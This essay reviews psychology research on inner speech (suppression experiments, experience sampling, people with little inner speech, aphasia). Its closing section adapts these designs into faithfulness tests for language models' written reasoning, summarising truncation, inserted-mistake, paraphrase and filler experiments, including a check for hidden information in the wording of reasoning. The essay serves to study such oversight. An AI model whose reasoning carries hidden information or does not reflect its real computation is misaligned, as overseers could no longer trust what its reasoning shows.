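In most of these experiments, people whose inner speech was suppressed got slower or made more mistakes but could still do the task. In the terms applied to written reasoning, their inner speech was used but not strictly necessary. They may have fallen back on a slower method. People who report little inner speech also switch between adding and subtracting about as well as others do.

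### Which tasks suffer

In *Verbal interference paradigms* (2022), Johanne Nedergaard, Mikkel Wallentin and Gary Lupyan reviewed 101 papers on verbal interference. The verbal second tasks they covered were repeating words, remembering words, making judgments about language, and shadowing (repeating continuous speech as one hears it). For each kind of main task, they counted the studies that found a selective effect.

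| Main task | Studies with a selective effect | Studies in all |
|---|---|---|
| Task switching | 16 | 16 |
| Memory, with word repetition as the second task | 10 | 12 |
| Mental arithmetic | 8 | 10 |
| Verbal reasoning | 4 | 8 |
| Theory of mind (working out what others think) | 1 | 4 |
| Navigation | 2 | 12 |

The table leaves out non-verbal reasoning, for which the counts in the review's table and text differ slightly. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion of Nedergaard and colleagues, who found no convincing evidence that inner speech is involved in this kind of reasoning.

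These counts of studies don't measure how large the effects were. A study in which suppression slowed people by a tenth of a second counts as much as one in which it halved their scores. A count of harms also leaves out the few tasks on which suppression improves performance.

The number of successes also depends on how sensitive the studies were. Suppose that suppression does impair verbal reasoning, but only slightly, so that each study has an even chance of detecting it. About four studies in eight would then succeed, which is what happened. If there were no effect, and each study had the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, four or more of the eight would succeed less than once in 2,000 times. So the verbal reasoning results are probably not all accidents, unless many failures went unpublished. Chance could more easily explain the navigation results, because with no real effect, two or more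 false alarms in twelve studies would happen about 12% of the time.

Even the task-switching result is a little suspicious, because all sixteen studies found an effect. If each study had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which is higher than in many psychology experiments, all sixteen would detect it only about 3% of the time. Either the effect is large enough to be very hard to miss or some failures went unpublished, and both could easily be true. The agreement between laboratories about cues is better evidence, since a preference for publishing positive results would not by itself make the effect shrink when a cue such as a plus sign appears.

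The four positive results for verbal reasoning came from people with training or skill in the task, or from experiments that presented the premises one at a time. Suppose the premises are "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is taller than Clara". A reader who can see both sentences doesn't need to rehearse either, but if the first disappears before the second arrives, the reader has to remember it, probably by using the phonological loop. Suppression would then make people forget a premise without impairing the inference itself. The results with trained people may have a different explanation. They may have learned a procedure that they carried out in words, while untrained people relied on a mental picture or a hunch that suppression didn't affect. That would fit Vygotsky's idea of language as a tool that people learn to use.

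Mental arithmetic raises a similar question, because suppression may disturb either the calculation or the memory for interim results. Vallée-Tourangeau, Sirota and Vallée-Tourangeau gave people long sums to do while they repeated "the" or stayed silent. Some kept their hands down, and others could move numbered tokens around. Suppression hurt performance more among people who kept their hands down. Anxiety about mathematics predicted how much suppression hurt performance, but only when people couldn't move the tokens.

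People still do the adding themselves, but the tokens let them arrange the numbers and see which ones they have dealt with, so they have less to remember. A plus sign next to a number helps in a similar way when people switch tasks. In both cases, blocking inner speech harms performance less when people can see the information they would otherwise have to rehearse.

Most of these findings fit the view of Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson that language is primarily a tool for communication. Task switching may be an exception, depending on whether remembering "now subtract" is an example of language directing thought or just another use of verbal memory. It is hard to tell which from the suppression experiments, because they block the words in either case.

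### Finding the right corner

Navigation experiments once seemed to provide some of the best evidence that language makes a new kind of thought possible. A person watches an experimenter hide an object in one corner of a rectangular room. The person then closes their eyes, turns around until they lose their bearings, and tries to find the object.

The shape of the room narrows the search to two corners. If the object was in a corner with a long wall on the left and a short wall on the right, the diagonally opposite corner has the same arrangement. Painting one wall a different colour distinguishes the two corners. Adults use the colour and go to the correct corner. In the early experiments, rats and young children still searched the two corners about equally often.

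In *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999) tested whether language explains the difference. In their first experiment, adults did the task while shadowing continuous speech (repeating it as they heard it). Like the rats and the children, they relied on the shape of the room and ignored the colour. In the second experiment, adults shadowed a rhythm instead and still used the colour.

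Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had included a non-verbal second task, so they could argue that distraction alone was not the cause. They proposed that people have separate systems for the shape of a space and for features such as colour, and that language lets them easily combine the two in phrases like "to the left of the coloured wall". If they were right, language would do more than help people remember, because people without access to it would be unable to combine two pieces of information they already had. This is close to what defenders of language as a medium of thought would predict.

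The result has not replicated well. Ratliff and Newcombe repeated the first experiment in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, and their adults did not rely on shape alone while shadowing. The review's twelve navigation studies found only two selective effects, so the original finding looks like an exception.

One possible reason is that the two shadowing tasks in 1999 were not equally hard. To shadow speech, people have to listen to a stream of words they can't predict and repeat each one while hearing the next. Shadowing a rhythm is probably easier. The adults who shadowed speech may have had too little attention left to think about the wall at all. Whatever the reason, an effect that depends this much on the details of the procedure can't show that people need language to combine shape and colour.

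### Faults of the method

The failure of the reorientation result is partly specific to that experiment, but the weakness in its control is common. Foot tapping is a convenient second task because it uses no words, but it is also very easy and requires people to keep track of less than reciting the months does. If reciting impairs performance and tapping does not, the cause may be difficulty instead of language. Experimenters could check by measuring how well people do each second task alone, but few do.

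Nedergaard and colleagues also found that researchers rarely measured how well people did the second task during the main one. This can hide an effect. For example, someone told to say "ba" every 750 milliseconds might slow to every 1,500 milliseconds whenever the main task gets hard. Their main-task score may then stay the same because they stopped suppressing their inner speech just when they needed it. People may instead concentrate on saying "ba" on time and do worse on the main task as a result. In Gaillard's experiment, an experimenter listened and reminded people to keep up with the metronome, which helps but leaves no figures for anyone else to check.

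Even a person who says "ba" on time may have some inner speech left. Suppression occupies the mouth and the planning of speech, but it doesn't clear the memory for speech sounds. With written lists, suppression typically removes the tendency to confuse similar-sounding items, because people can no longer turn the writing into silent speech. With spoken lists, the tendency often remains, because the sounds enter memory directly. The condensed inner speech that Vygotsky described may also be hard to block, if it involves little or no articulation.

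*Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks* (De Livio, Gervasi and colleagues, 2026) examined how 147 studies from the previous decade carried out suppression and found no agreed standard. People in these studies repeated meaningless syllables, words such as "December" or "California", single digits, or numbers such as 753. They said them aloud, whispered them, mouthed them or repeated them silently. Some kept to a set rhythm, which varied from study to study, and others chose their own.

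At least some of these differences probably affect the results. Saying three digits twice a second takes more working memory than saying one digit once a second. A word such as "Monday", unlike "ta", may bring a meaning to mind. A metronome helps people keep time but adds a sound to the task. When people are asked to repeat something silently, the experimenter can't hear whether they do. De Livio and colleagues found that in most studies, the researchers did not justify their choice of word by the effect they expected it to have. They also found no study that had tested whether repeating long words interferes more than repeating short ones, although this is a basic question and psychologists have used the method for decades.

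Researchers suppress inner speech, for example by having people repeat the word "the", for two purposes. Some want to find out whether a task needs inner speech. Others study something else, such as memory for pictures, and use suppression to stop people from naming what they see. The second group tends to describe its procedure less fully, perhaps because it treats suppression as routine. But its experiments depend just as much on suppression working. If people can still name some of the pictures while saying "the", the experimenter will mistake verbal memory for visual memory.

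De Livio and colleagues' review gives a reason to be careful about comparing rows in the table above. If researchers on task switching use more demanding forms of suppression than researchers on theory of mind, some of the difference between those rows may come from the method. The review covered methods and did not count effects, so it doesn't show whether the 2022 totals would still hold. It also left out other reviews, and its search was aimed away from clinical, developmental and brain-imaging work.

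### Blocking speech while people learn

Practice could also explain a null result, however good the second task is. People may have needed language to learn a skill, such as multiplication, but no longer need it to use the skill. Or they may still use language, but with so little effort that a second task doesn't disrupt it. Most suppression experiments test adults on abilities they have had for years.

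One way round this is to block speech while people learn something new. *Interfering with inner speech during action encoding impacts their execution*, by Gervasi, Mazzuca and colleagues, summarises three 2024 experiments in which Banks and Connell did this. In the first, people watched a video of someone building a wooden birdhouse and then tried to build one. Suppression made them worse at building if it took place during both the video and the building, but not if it took place only during the building. In the second, which used Lego models, suppression again impaired performance when it took place while people watched, but not while they built. In the third, suppression also impaired performance more than another task in which people monitored sounds.

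Those objects are easy to describe because they have familiar names and parts. Gervasi and colleagues (2025) instead used movements with no obvious purpose. They showed 104 Italian adults videos of two actions, each a series of four movements with a wooden cylinder, such as sliding it to one side or flipping it over. While watching, half of the participants said "sa" twice a second, and half tapped their right middle finger at the same rate. All participants then performed the actions without speaking or tapping.

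More people in the suppression group than in the tapping group failed to perform even one action correctly. The odds of this, calculated from the published coefficient, were about three times as high in the suppression group (*p* = 0.019). Among participants who got at least one action right, the suppression group was slightly less accurate and performed the movements slightly less well, but neither difference was statistically significant.

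The paper's abstract describes these results as confirming the hypotheses, which is too strong. Gervasi and colleagues report one further significant difference, in the median quality of the movements (*p* = 0.001), but the test seems to treat every trial as independent. Its statistic is about 1.5 million, while the maximum would be 2,704 with one score for each person and 52 people in each group. Fifty attempts by one person are less informative than one attempt by each of fifty people, so this *p*-value is much too small.

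On the other hand, the comparison of accuracy may understate the effect. It leaves out everyone who failed completely, and more of them were in the suppression group, so it compares people who coped with suppression with nearly all of the other group. Tapping may also have made the actions harder to learn, since people tapped with the hand they would later use. We can't tell whether it did, because there was no group without a second task. If it did, the effect of losing inner speech would be larger than the difference between the groups.

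## How often people think in words, and how some manage without them

An experimenter who has people say "ba" while doing a sum assumes that they would otherwise talk to themselves, but some of them may not. If people differ widely in how much inner speech they have, saying "ba" blocks it in some participants but has none to block in others, and the group average hides this difference.

When asked how often they talk to themselves, people say well over half the time on average. Researchers find inner speech much less often when they interrupt people at random moments and ask what was in their minds.

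### A random beep and an interview

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed the best-known method of random interruption, Descriptive Experience Sampling (DES). Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013) describe the procedure in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*. A participant carries a beeper through an ordinary day, and it sounds about six times at random. Each time, the participant tries to catch what they were experiencing just before the beep and writes a few notes. Within 24 hours, the researchers interview the participant about each of those moments. They ask what the participant was experiencing, and discuss inner speech only if the participant describes some. The participant then repeats the process on several more days.

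The repetition trains participants. Hurlburt (2018), in *On Investigating Inner Experience*, reports that on the first day, people describe how they had felt all day, how the beep startled them, or what they generally do. DES researchers discard those first reports. People also tend to use "I was saying to myself" for experiences that weren't speech. A participant might report saying to himself that a man was a jerk, but be unable to recall any words when the interviewer asks exactly what he said. The interviewer doesn't dispute the report, but asks him to note the words if it happens again. On later days, such participants often stop reporting inner speech.

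Hurlburt thinks participants have learned to describe their experience more accurately, and that the man in the example was simply angry. But they may also have learned that mentioning inner speech leads to a question they can't answer. Asking for exact words also suits full sentences better than the condensed inner speech that Vygotsky described. Hurlburt considers a large undercount unlikely because inner speech is among the easiest experiences to recognise and describe. That seems right for complete sentences but is less obvious for fragments.

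The examples of inner speech that Hurlburt and colleagues give are mostly complete phrases. A woman driving past a restaurant she had never noticed silently exclaimed "Thai food!" Another looked at her little toe and told herself it was ugly. A third, watching a police programme, silently yelled at the television to turn off the sirens. All three were commenting on what they saw or heard, not solving a problem. The example closest to planning is a man who silently repeated "I don't want to go" as he worked out what to tell a friend who was about to call. So even a perfect measure of inner speech in everyday life might reveal little about how often people use words to work something out.

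### What people estimate and what the beeper finds

Because DES takes so long, Hurlburt's group also wrote a short questionnaire on the same experiences. Heavey, Moynihan and colleagues gave it to 260 psychology students for *Measuring the Frequency of Inner-Experience Characteristics by Self-Report* (2019). For one item, "How frequently do you talk to yourself in your inner voice?", the students marked a line from "Never" to "Always". For another, they marked what portion of their inner experience was in inner speech, on a line from "None" to "All". With each line scored from 0 to 100, the average answers were 71 and 66, respectively.

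The same data suggest that these numbers are not really percentages of time. The students also estimated how much of their experience consisted of mental images, feelings, attention to sensations, and thoughts with neither words nor images. With inner speech included, their average estimates add up to 282%. Some overlap is possible, since a person can feel annoyed and silently say so at the same moment, but 282% would mean that students average nearly three of the five at any moment. The two inner speech items were also meant to measure much the same thing, but their correlation was only 0.33.

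In 2022, Hurlburt's group published three studies, with 16, 12 and 13 people, that compared questionnaires with DES in the same participants. Participants used inner speech around 60% of the time according to the questionnaires, but around 20% according to DES. The correlation between the two measures was close to zero in all three studies, so a person's questionnaire score revealed little about their DES score.

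Critics reply that the two figures measure different things. One of the questionnaires covers how often people talk to themselves in particular situations, and someone who always does so after a mistake may be silent for most of the day. This objection is strong against questions about situations but weaker against the question about the portion of inner experience. Answers to that question are supposed to be proportions, although the total of 282% suggests that people don't treat them that way.

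The near-zero correlation is harder to assess with so few people. In a study of 12 participants, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.57 and 0.57. Pooling three independent studies of this size narrows the range to roughly −0.33 to 0.33. A strong correlation between questionnaire and DES results would therefore probably have been detected, but a weak one could easily have been missed.

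The gap of 40 percentage points is too large and too consistent to be due to chance in small samples. Either people overestimate their inner speech, or DES misses some of it, or both. The questionnaire figures look wrong even without DES because they disagree with one another, but that doesn't mean the DES figure is right.

### Silent reading

The disagreement is even larger for reading, which ought to be easier to study because the words are already on the page and the researcher knows when the person is reading. Alan Moore and Eric Schwitzgebel found in 2018 that about 59% of readers reported inner speech when a beep sounded. The same year, Vincent Brouwers and colleagues, including Hurlburt, found that readers were silently speaking the text at only about 3% of beeps.

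According to Hurlburt's comparison of the two studies, Moore and Schwitzgebel tested 1,233 people, who first rated how often they heard an inner voice while reading. Each then began reading a poem or a short piece of fiction, and a single beep sounded after 30 to 90 seconds. The passage disappeared, and on a new screen they answered yes, no, or maybe to whether they had experienced inner speech in the split second before the beep.

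Brouwers and colleagues tested 16 people who had already completed four days of DES. The participants read whole short stories by F. Scott Fitzgerald and Ernest Hemingway, and the first of eight beeps came on the 24th page. The researchers then interviewed them in the usual way. If all 16 completed all eight samples, 3% is about four of the 128 samples.

Hurlburt calculates that the difference is far too large to be due to chance. His test statistic of 20.4 matches the result of counting each of the 16 readers only once, which is suitably cautious. But chance was never the most likely explanation, because the studies also differed in training, text length, time before the first beep and how the question was asked.

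Hurlburt emphasises the training. He suspects that Moore and Schwitzgebel's participants spent the first minute wondering what the experiment was about, and that silently saying the words of the question on the screen affected their answers. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither study tested them.

The two groups also counted different things. The 3% covers only silently speaking the text. Brouwers and colleagues separately described other experiences involving words, such as dwelling on one word from the story or silently making a remark about it. Moore and Schwitzgebel asked about inner speech in general, and the examples in their questionnaire were about *hearing* a voice read or hearing the characters speak. DES researchers distinguish between speaking silently and hearing a voice, so a reader who heard Hemingway's characters talking could truthfully have answered yes to Moore and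 Schwitzgebel's question without adding to the 3%.

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations fairly easily by asking trained DES participants Moore and Schwitzgebel's question on the screen, or by giving untrained people the whole short stories. For now, the contrast shows that reports of inner speech depend heavily on how researchers obtain them, but not which figure is closer to the truth.

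### Objections to the sampling method

The most common complaint about DES is that its samples are small. Hurlburt replies that a large sample reduces only random error. If most people wrongly believe that they talk to themselves constantly, surveying 1,233 of them will measure that belief more precisely but won't correct it. This is a good argument against relying on sample size alone, but it doesn't help with estimating a population average from 16 students in Nevada.

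Another worry is that open questions, which Hurlburt regards as a strength, let people leave out what they don't consider worth mentioning. In a 2010 study by Uttl and Kisinger, people who watched videos of car accidents and described everything they remembered seldom mentioned that the road was dry, but were almost always right about the road when asked. People who talk to themselves all day may likewise not think to mention their inner speech. However, asking about it directly may lead people to report inner speech that wasn't there. Since both kinds of question carry a risk, it would be useful to ask the same trained participants both.

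The interviewers may also influence what people report. They meet each participant several times, know their colleagues' earlier findings, and help settle how the participant describes each moment. Hurlburt concedes that, despite its precautions, his group may have led participants to play down inner speech, and that the data can't rule this out. He has invited sceptics, including Schwitzgebel, to examine the procedure closely. He also says that independent researchers should repeat the studies, which would be more convincing than further defence from his own laboratory.

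The last problem is that DES relies on introspection. The beep and the notes shorten how long a participant has to remember an experience, but the interview may take place a day later, and nobody else can check the report. Hurlburt and colleagues don't claim to have solved this, but they argue that DES disturbs experience less than other introspective methods do. They leave readers to judge whether its interviewers are skilled enough to trust.

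Critics also point out that people may talk to themselves mainly when something calls for it, while random beeps fall mostly on ordinary moments. Suppose someone talks through every difficult calculation but spends only 1% of the day calculating. Six beeps a day for four days would probably miss every calculation. That person could score zero on DES and still find sums much harder while having to say "ba".

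### Thoughts without words

DES participants often describe what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking. They report having a definite thought without words, images or any other symbols. For example, a person at a bus stop might wonder whether it would be quicker to walk, without silently saying the question or picturing the road.

Heavey and colleagues report that this kind of thinking, like inner speech, appears in roughly a quarter or more of DES samples. On the questionnaire, their students gave it an estimate of 38 out of 100, the lowest of the five kinds of experience. Many people find the idea strange, and some philosophers doubt that such thinking is possible. A sceptic can say that the words were there but went by too quickly to notice, or that the person put the thought together during the interview.

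Even accurate reports describe only what people experience. The brain might use language to produce the thought about the bus without the person experiencing any words. If Fodor is right, the words that someone does experience may play no part in producing the thought. Reports of wordless thought are therefore good evidence against the claim that all conscious thinking feels like talking, but weaker evidence about what produces the thinking.

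Across DES participants, the share of a person's samples that contain inner speech ranges from 0% to 100%. Some of this variation arises because each person provides few samples. With 24 samples, someone who uses inner speech 12% of the time has about a 5% chance of scoring zero. A score of zero therefore doesn't establish that a person has no inner speech, but it almost rules out a rate like 60%, at least for the moments the beeper samples.

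### Anendophasia

If some people really have little or no inner speech, psychologists can compare them with everyone else without having to block anyone's inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024) did this in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* and proposed the name anendophasia for a lack of experienced inner speech.

The researchers started with 1,037 people who had filled in a questionnaire. One of its statements was about thinking problems through by silently talking to oneself. The researchers recruited 47 people from the top of the range for inner speech and 46 from the bottom. The groups were similar in age, gender and education, and everyone did four tasks.

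In the memory task, people saw five words one at a time and then typed them in order. Some lists contained words that sound alike, such as "bought", "taut" and "caught". Others contained words that look alike but sound different, such as "cough" and "dough". In the rhyming task, people saw two pictures, for example a bone and a cone, and decided whether the names rhymed. In the third task, people added 3 to or subtracted 3 from a series of numbers. Sometimes a plus or minus sign or a colour showed which operation came next, and sometimes there was no cue.

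| Measure | More inner speech | Less inner speech |
|---|---|---|
| Words recalled in the right place, out of 5: unrelated words | 4.19 | 3.69 |
| Words that look alike | 3.72 | 3.52 |
| Words that sound alike | 3.43 | 3.02 |
| Correct judgments: rhymes with similar spelling | 92.0% | 84.5% |
| Rhymes with different spelling | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Pairs that don't rhyme | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| Alternating sums without a cue: time per answer | 2,679 ms | 2,710 ms |
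| Alternating sums without a cue: correct answers | 94.6% | 93.2% |

People with more inner speech remembered more words (*p* = 0.011) and judged rhymes more accurately (*p* = 0.005). They were not reliably faster at judging rhymes once the analysis allowed for differences between people and between pictures. The group with less inner speech included four non-native English speakers and the other group included none, but four people alone could not have produced differences this large.

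In the fourth task, people saw two silhouettes of cats or dogs and decided whether they were identical. They were about 80 milliseconds slower to tell apart two different dogs than a dog and a cat, perhaps because both dogs call up the same word. The delay didn't depend on how much inner speech people reported. Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest that the delay may not come from language, or that the task is too quick for inner speech to play much part.

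Among participants who said they had talked aloud to help themselves, the differences in memory and rhyming between people with more and less inner speech disappeared. Nedergaard and Lupyan conclude that speech helps whether it is silent or audible. This fits the phonological loop well, but participants chose whether to talk, and only 13 people with less inner speech did so in the memory task. Those who talked may have been more motivated. Assigning people at random to talk or keep quiet would show whether talking itself helps.

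One result sits awkwardly with the idea that the second group lacked inner speech. If they rehearsed words silently less often, they should have confused similar-sounding words less. The group with less inner speech recalled 0.67 fewer words from the sound-alike lists than from the unrelated ones. For the other group the drop was 0.76, and the analysis found no reliable difference between the two. It seems that both groups were storing the words by sound. (The study had limited power to detect a difference of this kind. The list also dates from a British experiment of 1966, and in most American accents "sort" and "wart" don't rhyme with "caught", which would have weakened the effect in both groups.)

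### Whether anyone has no inner speech at all

Lind (2025), in *Are There Really People With No Inner Voice?*, accepts the comparison between the groups as an original contribution but rejects the conclusion that some people have no inner speech. The criticism is fair, because Nedergaard and Lupyan selected people with low scores, not people who reported no inner speech. The cut-off for the lower group was 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, so someone could agree slightly with the statements about inner speech and still qualify. The study therefore describes people with less inner speech than average and can't show what happens in people who have none.

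The questionnaire may also be a poor measure of how often people talk to themselves. In the DES comparisons, similar questionnaires hardly predicted who would report inner speech when beeped. If the same is true of this one, the two groups may not have differed much in how often they talked to themselves. But they must have differed in something, because their answers predicted how well they remembered words and judged rhymes. Perhaps the questionnaire measures how readily people use words when a task calls for them, which random beeps would mostly miss.

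The study compares people who already differed, so it can't establish that inner speech caused the better scores. People who are good with the sounds of words may both remember lists well and notice their inner speech more. The suppression experiments give better evidence about cause, because the experimenter decides who says "ba".

### Why task switching did not suffer

The analysis detected no extra trouble with task switching among people with less inner speech. Trouble was expected, especially without a cue, because suppression harmed task switching in all sixteen of the studies that Nedergaard, Wallentin and Lupyan reviewed. Uncued alternation took 272 milliseconds longer than the average of the two single-operation lists for people with more inner speech, and 268 milliseconds longer for people with less.

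Nedergaard and Lupyan suggest that people with less inner speech have other strategies that work equally well. A person could picture a plus sign, hold out one finger for adding and two for subtracting, or do the sums in a rhythm of pairs. Someone who has rarely used words for this has had years to get good at another method, whereas a student who normally thinks "now subtract" and suddenly has to say "a-b-c" instead has had a few minutes at most. On this account the two findings don't conflict, because suppression experiments measure how much worse people do when they suddenly lose their usual method, while group comparisons measure how well people do with the method they have.

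Nedergaard and Lupyan found that uncued switching correlated more strongly with verbal memory among people with less inner speech (0.30 to 0.50) than among the others (0.16 to 0.30). This fits less well with the idea that people with less inner speech keep track with pictures or fingers, which would more naturally make their correlation weaker. But the groups were so small that even the widest gap those ranges allow, 0.50 against 0.16, is not statistically significant, so the difference is weak evidence.

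The task may also have been too easy to reveal a difference. Both groups answered faster without any cue than with colours, though they made more mistakes. The study could reliably detect only medium to large differences, and it had less power to test whether inner speech helps more when there is no cue, which is the relevant comparison here. Thirteen of the 46 people with less inner speech said they had talked aloud during the sums, so someone who rarely thinks in words can still say "plus, minus" when it is useful.

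So the result has at least three possible explanations. People with less inner speech may use a different cue, they may use inner speech mostly when they need it, or they may use it without noticing. Combining the two designs, by having such people do uncued switching while saying "ba", would separate the first explanation from the other two. If they keep track with their fingers or with mental pictures, suppression should disrupt them little more than tapping does. If they use inner speech, whether or not they notice it, suppression should disrupt them as much as it does everyone else.

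In a related comparison, people who can't imagine the sound of a voice, or can do so only faintly, judged the sounds of words under articulatory suppression, and their performance dropped less than other people's. This preliminary evidence suggests that at least some people have a different way of doing a task that others do by silently speaking. A larger repeat with better checks on the second task is under way.

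### People who have lost language

Aphasia removes much more than the experience of inner speech. People with global aphasia, the most severe form, can hardly speak or understand language, usually because a stroke has destroyed much of the language system in the left half of the brain. According to Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and plan.

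In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues published some of the clearest evidence on arithmetic, from tests of three men with large left-hemisphere lesions who had lost most of their grammar. The men could not reliably tell who had done what to whom in a sentence whose two nouns could be swapped, such as one about a man and a lion. But they coped with subtraction, where order also matters (12 − 5 and 5 − 12 have different answers), and could solve problems with brackets, in which part of the calculation has to come first. They had some difficulty with number words but could work with digits.

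This is better evidence than a slight effect of suppression would be, because the men could not have put the problem into a grammatical sentence. It rules out the idea that adults need the grammar of their language to handle the structure of a calculation. Adults may still need symbols of some kind, though. The digits were on paper in front of the men, as the tokens and plus signs were in the experiments described earlier, and written digits can hold an interim result just as a silently repeated "1410" can.

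Many people with aphasia do worse. Juliana Baldo and colleagues found in 2005 that stroke patients with poorer language also did worse on a card-sorting test, in which people have to discover a rule and notice when it changes. In the same study, healthy people got worse at the test under articulatory suppression. A large stroke that destroys language will often also damage neighbouring areas that people need for reasoning, so a patient may have lost the two abilities separately. The patients' results alone therefore don't establish that finding rules requires language.

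Patients with aphasia who solve a problem are more informative than those who fail, because if even one person can solve it without a certain ability, the problem doesn't require that ability. The researcher must still show that the ability is gone. Tests of speaking are not enough, since some people with aphasia retain more inner speech than their halting speech aloud suggests. If a patient also has severe trouble understanding language, it is less likely that they are silently using intact language. A patient may also retain a few words, which may be all that "add, subtract, add" requires.

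All these people learned arithmetic through language before their strokes, so their cases don't show whether anyone could learn it without language. Some evidence suggests that people may need language to learn exact numbers. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up without a conventional spoken or signed language and communicated with their own gestures. They lived among people who counted and used money, but they could not reliably match the number of objects in one set to another when there were more than three. They may have struggled because they never learned a counting routine, which is a rather specific piece of language, and the difficulty needn't extend to logic or planning.

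### Relying on words and needing them

Two people multiply 47 by 36 in their heads. One silently repeats "1410" (47 × 30) while working out 47 × 6, and the other pictures the digits. When an experimenter asks both to keep saying "ba", the first forgets the number and gets the wrong total, while the second still gets 1692. The first person would have needed inner speech to get the answer that day, but the second person's result would show that the multiplication can be done without it.

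A person *relies* on a process if blocking it makes them do worse, at least until they find another way. A process is *necessary for the task* if nobody could do the task without it, however long they practised and whatever method they used. Necessity depends on what the task demands, so it doesn't vary from person to person or week to week, as reliance can.

Articulatory suppression tests whether people rely on words for a task. Even a large effect can't show that the task requires words, since participants have no chance to learn another method. Longer practice under suppression would help. If people who sorted or added for several weeks while saying "ba" eventually did as well as people who tapped instead, they would have found another method. If they never caught up, it would be more plausible that the task requires words, though someone else might still find a method they had missed.

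If some people can do a task without words, that is evidence that the task doesn't require words, but other people may still rely on them. The results from the men Varley tested don't show that a healthy accountant adds up columns without inner speech. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson have good reason to use aphasia to argue that many kinds of thought don't require language. To claim that people who have language don't use it for these tasks, they need other evidence, such as the weak response of the brain's language areas during arithmetic.

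The average effect of suppression also depends on who takes part. Suppose that suppression adds 20 seconds to a page of sums for people who keep track in words and nothing for people who don't. A group in which 70% use words would slow down by 14 seconds on average, and a group in which 30% do would slow down by 6, though no individual would slow down by either amount. A small study of the second group might well find no significant effect. Two laboratories could therefore get different results entirely because they recruited different people. Experimenters could check for this by publishing the effect for each person, and by testing each person more than once to see whether the same people slow down again.

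## Turning the human experiments into tests for language models

Most designs psychologists use to study inner speech have a rough equivalent for language models. An experimenter can block written reasoning by putting filler text, such as a row of dots, in its place. The experimenter can also stop the reasoning partway and make the model answer, to find out how far the reasoning has got. The table pairs five of the psychologists' designs with the closest test for a model.

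| Human design | Test for a model | Where the pairing is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating "ba" during a task (articulatory suppression) | Filler text in place of the reasoning | A person can still think in pictures, one step after another. A model that writes only dots can't feed its results back to its lower layers. |
| Tapping a foot | Irrelevant text as long as the reasoning | Tapping leaves inner speech in place, but the irrelevant text replaces the reasoning. |
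| A visible plus or minus sign | An intermediate result in the prompt | The sign shows which step comes next, but the result does part of the work. |
| A beep at a random moment | Truncation | A beep asks about experience, whereas truncation demands an answer. |
| Studying people who report little or no inner speech (anendophasia) | Models trained to answer directly | The people have had years to find other methods. The model has whatever methods its training produced. |

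Some of these tests could match the human experiments more closely. Foot tapping burdens people without stopping their inner speech, so a better equivalent would keep the model's reasoning and add irrelevant text to it. Putting "47 × 30 = 1410" in a prompt does some of the arithmetic, which a plus sign doesn't. A list of steps without results ("multiply by 30, then by 6, then add") would be a closer equivalent to the plus sign.

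Cutting a model's reasoning short resembles the beeper method less closely. Someone whose beeper sounds halfway through a sum reports what was in their experience and then carries on. If an experimenter cuts off a model's reasoning after "1410" and asks for the answer, and the model gives 1692, then it was able to give the answer at that point. But the request may have started the computation that produced the answer, so we can't conclude that the model had already computed 1692.

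An experimenter can train two copies of the same model, one to write reasoning and one to answer directly. This is an advantage over studying anendophasia, where Nedergaard and Lupyan had to compare people who already differed. But the training may teach the direct-answering copy new shortcuts, so its success wouldn't show how the reasoning copy gets its answers.

### The first set of tests

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, assembled the first broad set of such tests. They used a dialogue assistant with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they collected 100 samples of written reasoning, which averaged only four sentences, and then intervened in four ways:

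- Truncation: they cut the reasoning after each sentence, or before the first one, and asked for the answer.
- Inserted mistakes: a second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained an error, and the first model continued from there.
- Paraphrase: a model that couldn't see the question reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the first model again continued. If the exact wording carried hidden information, accuracy should fall.
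- Filler: they replaced the reasoning with ellipses, from none at all up to the length of the longest sample for that question.

One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly worked out that 7.2% of the population had at least four. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. (The paper describes this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% was slightly closer.)

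The last two columns below show roughly how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the points where the researchers intervened.

| Question set | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer changed: truncation | Answer changed: mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
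| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59% | 63% | 11% | 20% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82% | 84% | 7% | 15% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

Filler did not raise accuracy on any set, and long rows of ellipses slightly lowered it on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. Paraphrasing rarely made much difference. So neither the extra tokens nor the exact wording seems to explain the benefit of reasoning, at least in this model.

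The LogiQA results show why accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether a model uses its written reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet truncating it changed about a quarter of the answers. The reasoning must have changed right answers to wrong ones nearly as often as wrong answers to right ones.

Inserting mistakes changed more answers than truncation did on all eight sets. Part of that difference may be due to chance, because the model wrote the rest of its reasoning again after each inserted mistake, with some randomness in its choice of words. It might sometimes have reached a different answer even if the sentence had been left unaltered. Having the model continue from the original sentence would have shown how often its answer changed without a mistake.

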